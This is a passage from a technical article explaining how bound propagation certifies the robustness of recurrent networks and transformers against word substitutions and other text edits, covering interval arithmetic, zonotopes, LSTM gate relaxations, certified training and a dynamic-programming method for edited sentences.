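# Certifying robustness by bound propagation: recurrent networks, bidirectional transformer encoders and causal language models

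## What a robustness certificate proves and how bounds are computed

A robustness certificate proves that a model gives the same prediction for every input in a specified set of altered inputs, called the perturbation set. Most methods for finding such proofs use bound propagation. They start from the range of values the altered inputs can take and compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each value inside the network. If the final ranges allow only one prediction, the proof succeeds. The field first developed around image classifiers, where an altered input is an image with slightly changed pixels. Text raises other difficulties because words are discrete and an edit can change a sentence's length.

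Most of the work on text uses recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a running summary, while a transformer lets positions in the sentence exchange information directly. Recurrent networks are often said to be easier to certify. Judging that claim requires understanding what a certificate covers, how the bounds are computed, and where they become loose.

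A classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative can be tested on every allowed variant of a short sentence. If "enjoyable" and "pleasant" may replace "nice", and "movie" may replace "film", then "a nice film" has 3 × 2 = 6 variants, counting the original. Real reviews have too many variants to test this way. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) let up to eight near neighbours replace each word. The median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, then had 10<sup>31</sup> variants, and the largest count was 10<sup>271</sup>.

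### Failed attacks and proofs

An attack searches for a variant of a sentence that changes the classifier's prediction. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust on that sentence, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that such a variant exists. Most published defences for text train models on altered examples, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022).

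When the perturbation set is small enough to enumerate, we can measure how often an attack misses a harmful variant. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, tested a character-level sentiment model, allowing one swap of adjacent characters and one keyboard slip per sentence. The model's accuracy was 63.9% under HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose edits, but 34.8% when they tried every variant. HotFlip therefore missed a harmful variant for about 29% of the test sentences. The model had trained on HotFlip examples, which probably raised its accuracy under that attack, but a normally trained version also showed a gap (36.5% against 23.0%).

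Verification approaches the same quantity from the other side. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, write it as an optimisation problem. Let $f_y(x)$ be the score that the model gives to label $y$ on input $x$. For the correct label $y_0$ and a rival $y'$, the worst-case margin is

$$\mathcal{M}(y_0, y') = \min_{x \in \text{perturbation set}} \left[ f_{y_0}(x) - f_{y'}(x) \right].$$

If this number is positive for every rival label, no altered input can change the prediction. A method is sound if it never certifies an input that has a harmful variant. It is complete if it also certifies every input that has no harmful variant. A method that computes $\mathcal{M}$ exactly is both sound and complete. One that computes only a guaranteed lower bound on $\mathcal{M}$ is still sound but usually not complete, because a negative bound can mean either that the classifier is fragile on that sentence or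 that the bound is too loose.

Verifiers accept incomplete methods because complete verification is NP-complete even for plain networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, *x*). Li and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Practical tools therefore combine complete and incomplete methods. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the yearly verification contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, first computes a fast incomplete bound. If that bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem, for example into the cases where some ReLU's input is negative and where it is positive, and bounds each part again. Most of the contest's networks are small by the standards of language models.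 Its sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and the two networks in its ViT benchmark, which tests transformers on images, have at most 76,000, though a few networks in other benchmarks have tens of millions or more.

Unsound tools risk a heavy penalty in that contest, where a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. One entrant, SobolBox, infers that a property holds from sampled outputs, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Rounding can also undermine more careful tools, because most of their proofs assume exact real arithmetic. Li and colleagues cite two teams who exploited rounding to make supposedly complete verifiers give wrong answers, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the decision boundary can change sides depending on the details of execution. This is mainly a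 concern for certificates with a margin near zero.

### Three perturbation sets

A certificate is only as useful as the set it covers, and work on text uses three main kinds.

The simplest perturbation set is a ball around the word embeddings, the vectors by which a network represents words. Each perturbed word's vector may move by at most ε. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every coordinate may shift by up to ε independently; under the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line length of the shift is at most ε. A ball's size is set by one parameter, ε, which makes methods easy to compare, but almost none of the points inside it correspond to a word. The set's shape can also affect the result. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, that could be distinguished using sets fitted to actual paraphrases but not using balls of radius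 0.002.

Synonym substitution perturbs a sentence by replacing its words. Each position $i$ of the sentence $x$ has a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed words, including the original, and the perturbation set contains every combination of choices. Jia and colleagues turn each list into a box by taking the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate over the listed words. The box contains all the allowed word vectors but also many vectors that belong to no word, so some looseness enters before the network computes anything. Jia and colleagues also checked what happens if all synonyms share one vector, so that substitutions have no effect. Chains of near-synonyms then merged, and 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

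String transformations are more general. Zhang and colleagues describe a perturbation set by a list

$$\{(T_1, \delta_1), \ldots, (T_n, \delta_n)\},$$

where each transformation $T_i$ pairs a pattern for the substrings it may touch with a rule for what may replace them, and $\delta_i$ caps how many times it applies. Edited substrings may not overlap. Let $T$ delete a stop word such as "are" or "at". With δ = 1, the sentence "They are at school" yields itself, "They at school" and "They are school"; δ = 2 adds "They school". The sets grow quickly. Up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym swaps in a 56-word sentence give at most 68,002 variants, which a computer can enumerate, but four character deletions and one keyboard slip in a text of 300 characters give about 20 billion.

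Using one box per position works for synonym substitutions because each word keeps its position. Deletions, insertions and duplications change the sentence's length and shift every later word, so the boxes no longer line up with the words. If the third word is deleted, for example, the fourth becomes the third. Zhang and colleagues could build boxes only for transformations that preserve length, and handled the others by search.

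### Intervals and the cost of lost dependence

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. When two values are added, their lower bounds are added and their upper bounds are added. When a value is multiplied by a negative constant, both bounds are multiplied by it and then swapped. An increasing function such as ReLU is applied to each bound. Each rule is sound, meaning that it returns an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable value and possibly some unreachable ones. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that sound rules stay sound when applied in sequence, so the bounds for the whole network are also sound. Computing them takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

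A small example shows the weakness of interval arithmetic. If $x$ ranges over [−1, 1], then $x - x$ is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds $-x$ by [−1, 1] and adds this to the interval for $x$, which gives [−2, 2]. Both intervals are correct, but they don't record that the two values come from the same $x$, so the sum allows for $x = 1$ in one place and $x = -1$ in the other. In a network, this happens at every layer because each neuron feeds many others whose outputs are later combined, and each layer starts from the already loose bounds of the one before.

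The remedy is to let each value keep some record of its origin. If the method stores the expression $x$ instead of the range [−1, 1], the subtraction gives $x - x = 0$ exactly. Expressions of this kind pass through additions and constant multiplications without loss. The difficulty is the nonlinear steps, and for those, put a ReLU into the example and compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

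For positive $x$ the result is 0 and for negative $x$ it is $-x$, so the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 2].

Linear relaxation bounds the nonlinear function between two straight lines. On [−1, 1], ReLU lies on or below the line $(x+1)/2$, which joins its end points, and on or above any line $\alpha x$ with a slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting the upper line into $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ gives $y \le (x+1)/2 - x = (1-x)/2$, which is at most 1. Substituting the lower line gives $y \ge (\alpha - 1)x$, so the lower bound on $y$ improves from −1 at α = 0 to the exact value of 0 at α = 1. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so a program can choose the one that gives the tightest bound. α,β-CROWN tunes its relaxations by gradient ascent.

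A zonotope is a set of vectors written as a centre plus shared noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) writes it as $A\nu + a$, where $a$ is the centre, $\nu$ the noise terms and $A$ the matrix of their coefficients. A layer that multiplies by weights $W$ and adds a constant $c$ turns $A$ into $WA$ and $a$ into $Wa + c$, with no loss of precision. Here $x$ is the noise term $\epsilon_1$. Albarghouthi's rule for ReLU encloses the function in a slanted band with parallel edges and adds a new noise term, $\epsilon_2$, for the position inside the band, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ becomes $0.25 + 0.5\epsilon_1 + 0.25\epsilon_2$. Subtracting $x$ leaves $0.25 - 0.5\epsilon_1 + 0.25\epsilon_2$, whose range is [−0.5, 1].

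| Method | $x - x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Intervals | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| Zonotope | 0 | [−0.5, 1] |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 | 0 | [−1, 1] |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 1 | 0 | [0, 1] |

Li and colleagues rank zonotopes as looser than linear relaxation when both start from the same intermediate ranges. In the table, this ranking holds for the better slope but not for the worse one, so such rankings describe tendencies. Products of two uncertain values, which occur in attention and in the gates of some recurrent networks, need their own relaxations.

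### Forward and backward propagation

Linear relaxation can propagate bounds forward or backward through the network. Forward propagation keeps a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, each a linear function of the perturbed inputs. Backward propagation starts from the output and writes it as a linear combination of the neurons in the previous layer. It then replaces each neuron with whichever of its two linear bounds keeps the output bound valid, and repeats this until only the inputs remain.

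For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$, forward and backward passes give the same bounds. They can differ when a neuron reaches the output along several paths. Suppose the output contains −3.5*a* from one path and +2*a* from another, where *a* is the output of an earlier ReLU, ranges over [0, 7] and has the constant 0 as its lower line. By the time the paths meet, a forward pass has replaced *a* by its upper line on the first path and by 0 on the second, so the lower bound is −3.5 × 7 + 0 = −24.5. A backward pass first adds the coefficients to get −1.5*a* and then relaxes once, which gives −1.5 × 7 = −10.5. The forward bound is looser because it relaxes the two occurrences of *a* separately, a milder form of the problem with $x - x$.

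Backward propagation is also more efficient for classifiers. Forward propagation stores a coefficient for every perturbed input number, which for a sentence means the number of perturbed words times the embedding dimension. Backward propagation needs one set of coefficients per output, and a sentiment classifier has only one or two outputs. But relaxing a ReLU first requires a range for its input. Computing all these ranges with backward passes takes roughly one pass per neuron, so a common compromise computes the inner ranges with interval propagation, which is faster, and uses backward propagation only for the final output bounds.

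Precision matters in the final comparison of scores as well as in the layers. Albarghouthi gives an example with two output scores, $2 + \epsilon_1$ and $4 + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$. Their separate ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so comparing the intervals fails to certify robustness. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels the shared $\epsilon_1$ and leaves $2 + \epsilon_2$, which is at least 1, so the certificate holds.

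These techniques don't remove all the looseness. In the comparisons that Li and colleagues review, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, which requires solving a linear program, certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete methods did. They also report that linear relaxations certified nothing useful beyond about ten layers, because each layer amplifies the looseness in the bounds it receives. That finding concerns feed-forward image networks, but depth is a concern for text too, since a recurrent network processes a long sentence in a long chain of steps.

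### Recurrent updates and attention

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates once per word:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the $t$-th word, and $F$ is the same function at every step. A classifier can predict the label from the last state. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loop unrolls into an ordinary network with $n$ copies of $F$ in sequence, so bound propagation applies without new principles.

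A transformer replaces the chain by attention. At each position $i$, learned matrices turn the current vector into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values,

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The function that turns scores into weights summing to one is the softmax. A transformer stacks many such layers, with small feed-forward networks in between.

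The range of $j$ and $m$ matters most for certification. In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, they run over all positions of the sentence. In a causal decoder such as GPT, they run only from 1 to $i$, so each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. Replacing the fifth word of a ten-word sentence therefore leaves the first four positions of a causal decoder unchanged in every layer, just as it leaves the first four states of a left-to-right recurrent network unchanged. In a bidirectional encoder, the same replacement can change all ten positions after a single layer.

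### Certified radius, certified accuracy and certified training

For balls around embeddings, the usual measure is the certified radius, the largest ε for which a method proves that the prediction stays the same. It depends on both the network and the method, so a tighter method can raise it without changing the network's weights.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate. Exhaustive accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly on every member of the perturbation set, which only enumeration can establish. For any sound method and any attack,

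$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{exhaustive accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

When there are too many variants to enumerate, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues report both bounds for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter along the sentence, on 1,000 IMDB reviews. A network trained with randomly substituted words kept 35.2% accuracy under a genetic attack, which breeds and recombines candidate variants, but IBP certified only 0.3%, so its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures. For a network trained to be certifiable, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, which narrows the range to 0.8 percentage points.

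That second network is a product of certified training. The usual objective of training is a small loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Jia and colleagues add the worst-case loss that IBP computes over the whole perturbation set and minimise

$$(1 - \kappa)\,\text{loss} + \kappa\,\text{upper bound on the loss},$$

with κ between 0 and 1. They begin with boxes of zero width and widen them as training proceeds. Training of this kind does two things at once: it makes the model more robust, and it steers the weights towards values for which interval arithmetic happens to be tight. Part of the gain came from the embeddings. The network learned a transformation of the word vectors under which synonyms fit snugly into a box, and without it certified accuracy on development data never passed 52.2%.

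A low certified accuracy in a normally trained network may therefore be due more to loose bounds than to a lack of robustness. Comparing two architectures is of little use unless the certification method, training and perturbation set are the same for both.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass over the training data took two to four times as long. Checking the 1,000 reviews with certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Accuracy can fall much further when the over-approximation is poor. Zhang and colleagues trained their character-level sentiment model purely on interval bounds, for swaps and keyboard slips together, and accuracy on unaltered sentences dropped to 58.8%, from 77.0% under normal training. They attribute the loss to the over-approximation, which makes the training penalise errors on inputs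 that no permitted edit can produce.

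## Bound propagation through recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, earlier words affect later computation only through the hidden state, which has a fixed size. Computing the next state requires only the current state and the next word. A verifier that uses intervals can therefore store one box for the current state, combine it with the box for the next word to compute the new state's box, and then discard the old one. For a state of 32 numbers, it stores 64 bounds for the state, however long the sentence is. Its running time is proportional to the number of words.

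The fixed-size state helps intervals most, but they are the loosest of these methods. Methods that track dependence lose part of this advantage. To express a bound at step $t$ in terms of the inputs, a backward pass has to cross all $t$ steps. The verifier needs such passes at every step to find the ranges for its relaxations, so the work grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. A zonotope keeps its existing noise terms and gains new ones at every nonlinear operation.

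### How bounds widen from step to step

The simplest recurrent networks, known as vanilla RNNs, compute

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b).$$

To see how uncertainty builds up, leave out the tanh and take a single unit with weight $w$ on its previous value. Let $r_t$ be the radius of its interval, meaning half the width. Multiplying by $w$ scales the radius by $|w|$, and if each step also adds new uncertainty $e$, then

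$$r_t = |w|\, r_{t-1} + e, \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

At $w = 0.5$ the radius stays below 2*e* for a sentence of any length. At $w = 1$ it grows by *e* per step and reaches 20*e* after 20 steps. At $w = 1.2$ it reaches about 187*e* after 20 steps and about 45,000*e* after 50.

Whether this growth means the bound is loose depends on where *e* comes from. If *e* comes from words that an attacker may change, the unit's value can vary that much, so the bound is exact. If it comes from replacing a curve with straight lines, the later steps amplify an approximation error, so the bound is loose.

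Intervals lose more precision when several units interact. Suppose the state has two numbers, its possible values start as an upright square, and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, so after 20 steps interval propagation returns a box 1,024 times as wide as the first. The true set has only rotated and is as wide as it was at the start. A zonotope represents each rotation exactly.

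In a tanh network, a unit's bounds stop widening as they approach −1 and 1. Bounds that wide carry almost no information, because every tanh output lies in that range.

The case $w = 0.5$ also suggests a way to avoid following the chain step by step. If the radius is at most 2*e* before a step, it is at most 0.5 × 2*e* + *e* = 2*e* afterwards, so the bound holds at every step and is called an invariant. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, search for invariants automatically, which reduces the recurrent problem to simpler non-recurrent ones. They report that their prototype outperformed earlier tools by orders of magnitude. But Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that the approach covers only vanilla RNNs, not the more widely used LSTM.

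### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. At each step, four linear maps of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ produce vectors $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$. The network then computes

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t) \odot c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t) \odot \tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t) \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The three sigmoid terms act as gates. The gate $\sigma(f_t)$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, $\sigma(i_t)$ sets how much new content enters, and $\sigma(o_t)$ sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state.

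Zonotopes and linear relaxations handle the linear maps without difficulty, but the three products each unit computes per step are harder to bound because both factors are usually uncertain. In $\sigma(o_t)\tanh(c_t)$, for example, the first factor depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, and the second depends on the cell state built up since the start of the sentence.

To bound the product of two intervals, Jia and colleagues multiply the end points in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. If $o_t$ and $c_t$ both range over [−1, 1], then $\sigma(o_t)$ lies in [0.27, 0.73] and $\tanh(c_t)$ in [−0.76, 0.76], so their product lies in [−0.56, 0.56]. This range is exact when the two factors vary independently.

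The gates of an LSTM rarely vary independently, since they all receive the same word and the same previous state. Suppose that for one unit the forget and input gates have pre-activations $f_t = x$ and $i_t = -x$, with $x$ in [−1, 1], and that $c_{t-1}$ and $\tanh(g_t)$ both equal 0.5. Because $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, the new cell state is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0.27, 0.73]. If the verifier encloses each sigmoid between two parallel lines, the terms in $x$ cancel and the range shrinks to [0.493, 0.507].

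For the cell state, the forget gate $\sigma(f_t)$ takes the place of $w$ in the recursion above. It is always below 1, so it shrinks the uncertainty from earlier steps. But uncertainty about the gate adds to $e$, and that uncertainty grows as the bounds on $h_{t-1}$ widen. An LSTM's bounds can therefore still widen from step to step.

### Three ways to bound a gate product

When both factors vary, the verifier must bound the product with planes instead of lines. For $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, it searches for one plane $Av + Bz + C$ that stays below the product over the whole rectangle of possible values, and another that stays above it. The surface is neither convex nor concave, and Ryou and colleagues explain that no closed formula gives the tightest planes.

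Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, find the planes by gradient descent, solving a small optimisation problem for each product. Backward propagation then gives an upper bound on each output score of the form $\sum_t a_t \cdot x_t + b$. If every input may move by up to ε in the $\ell_p$ norm, the largest value of this bound is

$$\sum_t a_t \cdot x_t^{0} + \varepsilon \sum_t \lVert a_t \rVert_q + b, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

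where $x_t^0$ is the unaltered input. A lower bound follows in the same way. The planes themselves depend on ε, so POPQORN finds the certified radius by repeated trial, raising ε after a successful proof and lowering it after a failure.

The optimisation is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for LSTMs with 14 steps. Ko and colleagues also applied the method to an LSTM that classifies questions, computing a separate radius for each word. In a question about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest radii.

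Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, use zonotopes and replace the optimisation by formulas. Their simpler version treats the sigmoid and the tanh as two separate quantities $x$ and $y$, with ranges centred on $x_0$ and $y_0$, and is equivalent to writing

$$xy = x_0 y + y_0 x - x_0 y_0 + (x - x_0)(y - y_0).$$

The first three terms are linear. The magnitude of the last is at most the product of the two radii, so a new noise term can replace it. In the example with $o_t$ and $c_t$ in [−1, 1], this gives $0.5\tanh(c_t) \pm 0.18$. The range is still [−0.56, 0.56], but the expression now keeps the part that comes from $c_t$ separate, so later operations can cancel it.

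This version introduces three errors per product, one each for the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication. The full version bounds $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ directly between two parallel planes, with nine cases depending on where the input ranges lie, so it introduces only one error. For an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps, this raised the average certified radius from 0.0031 to 0.0056 and the running time from 21 to 91 minutes. POPQORN reached 0.0054 on the same network but took about 25 hours.

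Prover, Ryou and colleagues' verifier, first samples 100 random points in the rectangle. It then uses a linear program to find the plane that lies below the surface at all of these points with the smallest total gap. This plane may still cut through the surface between the points, so Prover computes the largest overshoot and lowers the plane by that amount. The correction is exact because the largest overshoot can occur only at a corner or where the relevant derivatives are zero, and Prover can find these points by solving simple polynomial equations.

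A plane that fits the surface less closely can give a better final margin. Prover therefore computes five candidate planes, one from samples across the whole rectangle and four from triangles cut by its diagonals, and takes a weighted average. Any average with non-negative weights that sum to one remains sound, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the final margin without risking a false certificate. On a two-layer digit classifier with ε = 0.013, Prover certified 39% of images with fixed planes and 89% with adjusted ones.

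On a seven-step digit classifier, Prover took 65 seconds per image with fixed planes and 348 seconds with adjusted ones, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of Prover also certified larger radii than POPQORN. These figures can't be used to rank Prover against Cert-RNN, because Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN in a different set-up from the one Du and colleagues used for Cert-RNN.

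Prover also handled larger models, including a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units. On a classifier for 35 spoken words, it certified 75% of the tested recordings at a noise level of −110 decibels and 46% at −100 decibels. Even at −100 decibels, the peak of the noise is only one hundred-thousandth of the peak of the recording.

### What happens with longer inputs

The clearest evidence on sequence length comes from digit images, which a network can receive in a few large slices or many small ones. Ko and colleagues trained separate 32-unit LSTMs on images cut into 4, 7 and 14 slices. Every pixel could change by up to ε in all three, so the perturbation set stayed the same while the number of steps changed. They also ran an attack that searched for the smallest harmful change.

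| Steps | Average certified radius | Average change found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true radius lies between the two figures in each row. The certified radius halved between 4 and 14 steps, while the attack needed somewhat larger changes. This suggests that the bounds became looser and the networks did not become more fragile, although the attack may also have become less effective over more steps.

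Ryou and colleagues found a similar effect with tighter bounds. When every slice could vary by up to 0.01, Prover certified 91% of correctly classified images for a four-step LSTM but only 63% for a seven-step one. At four steps, increasing the width from 32 to 128 units or the depth from one to three layers raised the rate from 91% to 95%, so the number of steps mattered more than the size of the network.

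Better planes may also help less as the number of steps grows. Du and colleagues certified a radius 23% larger than POPQORN's for a one-step LSTM with 32 units, but only 4% larger for a seven-step one. Their results for vanilla RNNs are less regular, with certified radii of 0.0157, 0.0222, 0.0037 and 0.0270 at 2, 4, 7 and 14 steps. Differences between trained networks can evidently outweigh the effect of length.

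On film reviews averaging 22 words, Cert-RNN certified an average radius of 0.0207 for a vanilla RNN and 0.0080 for an LSTM. Du and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's multiplications amplify the error at each step. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the certified radius alone whether the LSTM's bounds are looser or the network is more fragile.

Bounds can also be loose because an over-approximation can include combinations of state values that the network never reaches. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that act over many steps, using statistics instead of bound propagation. Its method samples the states that arise when the agent acts and estimates, with high confidence, how often unwanted behaviour occurs. This scales to cases where exact methods become intractable, but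 it doesn't prove that every input is safe. The estimate also depends on how well the histories seen in training cover those that can occur.

### Changing several words at once

Du and colleagues ran their main tests with one step perturbed at a time. Such a certificate guarantees that altering any single word won't change the prediction, but altering two words together still might. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that the inputs with one perturbed step are a proper subset of those in which every step may vary, so robustness on the larger set implies robustness on the smaller one but not the reverse. The paper presents its method as the first certified defence against changes at many steps, though POPQORN, Prover and the work of Jia and colleagues had already allowed every step to vary.

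The larger set makes the relaxations worse because it widens the ranges they must cover. Tanh rises at most 0.08 above the straight line joining its end points on the range from 0 to 1, and at most 0.28 on the range from 0 to 2, so doubling the range more than triples the maximum gap. In Cert-RNN's tests on vanilla RNNs with 32 units, perturbing all steps instead of one lowered the certified radius from 0.0157 to 0.0126 for a two-step network and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 for a 14-step one. Some of that drop would occur even with exact bounds, since a larger perturbation set contains more ways to change the prediction.

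RNN-Guard counters the loss of precision by keeping two zonotopes that both contain all reachable values. The true values must lie in their intersection, so for each unit the verifier can take the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. According to Zhang, Du and colleagues, this method certified up to 2.18 times as many inputs as a single zonotope, with running time of the same order. When they also used the bounds in training, certified accuracy against changes at many steps was 15 to 68 percentage points higher than with other training methods.

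Certifying against changes to every word at once can be stricter than necessary when an attacker can make only a few edits. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang et al., 2021) uses the step-by-step structure of LSTMs to certify against such edits, including duplicated words.

### Training that keeps the bounds tight

The recursion $r_t = |w| r_{t-1} + e$ also suggests training as a remedy, since both $w$ and much of $e$ depend on the network's weights. In their IMDB experiments, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM and a bag-of-words model as well as the convolutional network. The LSTM was bidirectional, with one chain running forwards through the review and another backwards. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors and ignores their order. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by accuracy certified with intervals.

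| Model | Standard training | Training on random substitutions | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| Convolutional network | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

Interval bounds were useful for the LSTM only after certified training, when they certified 63.0% of reviews. That is within 1.7 points of the LSTM's accuracy under attack, so little looseness remained at test time. The LSTM was still less robust than the convolutional network, whose certified accuracy is 9.5 points higher than the LSTM's accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues suggest that interval bounds may be loose for recurrent networks because long computation paths amplify the looseness. If so, the looseness probably reduces robustness during training, because a loose bound penalises weights that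 are in fact safe.

They obtained similar certified accuracies with non-recurrent models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. Certified accuracy was 72.7% for a bag-of-words model and 72.4% for a model with attention between the two sentences. The attacker could change only the second sentence.

Certified training might have succeeded on reviews by making the LSTM forget earlier words quickly, since a small $w$ keeps bounds narrow but also erases information. To test whether a certifiable LSTM can remember, Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which the label is 1 if the first and last words of a sequence match and 0 otherwise. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. A left-to-right LSTM must therefore remember the first word until it reaches the last, whatever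 words come in between.

After certified training on 4,000 sequences, an LSTM with 300 units reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. In principle, an LSTM can solve the task by keeping its input gates near zero for the middle words, so that *e* almost vanishes, and its forget gates near one, so that it preserves the first word. Tight bounds therefore don't require a short memory. However, the model got stuck in a poor solution unless it trained with the ordinary objective for 50 passes over the data before the certified objective was introduced.

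The sequences were also only 3 to 10 words long, while IMDB reviews can run to hundreds. Bound propagation through a recurrent network is simple in structure because each step depends on one state and one word, and the bounds are sound for sequences of any length. But they may become too loose to certify anything, depending on the weights. In the IMDB tests, an LSTM had useful interval bounds only after it was trained for them.

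## Dynamic programming over edited sentences

One box per word is enough for synonym substitutions but not for deletions or duplications, which shift the later words. Running the network separately on every edited sentence avoids this problem but repeats most of the computation. For example, a left-to-right LSTM computes the same states for the first two words of "to the movie" and "to the film".

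Zhang et al. built ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification) on this overlap. ARC computes the states for a shared beginning only once, a form of dynamic programming, and uses intervals to cover many beginnings with one box. It certifies LSTMs against combinations of substitutions, insertions, deletions and duplications, each with its own limit. Xu et al. had published a similar dynamic program for substitutions in 2020, and Zhang et al. show that it is a special case of ARC.

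### The table of states

ARC fills in a table whose entries are sets of states. A state is the LSTM's hidden state and cell state together, since the network passes both to the next step. Let $x$ be the original sentence, and let $S$ record how many times each transformation is used. The entry $H^{S}_{i,j}$ is the set of all states the LSTM can reach after reading $i$ words of an edited sentence, where those words are produced from the first $j$ words of $x$ by using each transformation exactly as many times as $S$ specifies.

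The last piece of any edited beginning is either an original word left alone or the result of an edit. This gives a recurrence:

$$H^{S}_{i,j} = \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^{S}_{i-1,\,j-1}\} \;\cup\; \bigcup_{k} \{\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k(x_{j-s_k+1:j}),\; h \in H^{S_{k\downarrow}}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}.$$

The $k$-th transformation turns $s_k$ words into $t_k$ words, and $f_k$ lists the allowed replacements. The union runs over the transformations whose pattern matches the last $s_k$ of the first $j$ words. $S_{k\downarrow}$ is the record with one use of transformation $k$ removed. A substitution has $s = t = 1$, a duplication has $s = 1$ and $t = 2$, and a deletion has $s = 1$ and $t = 0$. When $z$ is empty, as after a deletion, $\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h)$ is $h$.

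The table starts from the network's initial state with an empty record. Edited substrings can't overlap, so every edited sentence splits into pieces in this way. Zhang et al. prove by induction that the recurrence produces exactly the sets in the definition. The entries at the last original word, across all records within the limits, contain the final states of all the edited sentences.

### An example by hand

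Suppose the sentence "to the movie" can be edited by at most one deletion of "to" or "the" and at most one replacement of "movie" with "film" or "movies". There are three choices for the deletion (none, "to" or "the") and three for the last word, so the perturbation set has nine sentences. The table below shows which edited beginnings contribute a state to each entry.

| Original words read | No edits | One deletion | One substitution | One of each |
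|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | to | (empty) | – | – |
| to the | to the | the; to | – | – |
| to the movie | to the movie | the movie; to movie | to the film; to the movies | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

The entry for one deletion after "to the" contains two states, one from each part of the recurrence. The first comes from the entry above, where "to" has already been deleted, and the LSTM then reads "the". The second comes from the no-edit entry for "to" and stays unchanged when "the" is deleted, because the LSTM doesn't take another step.

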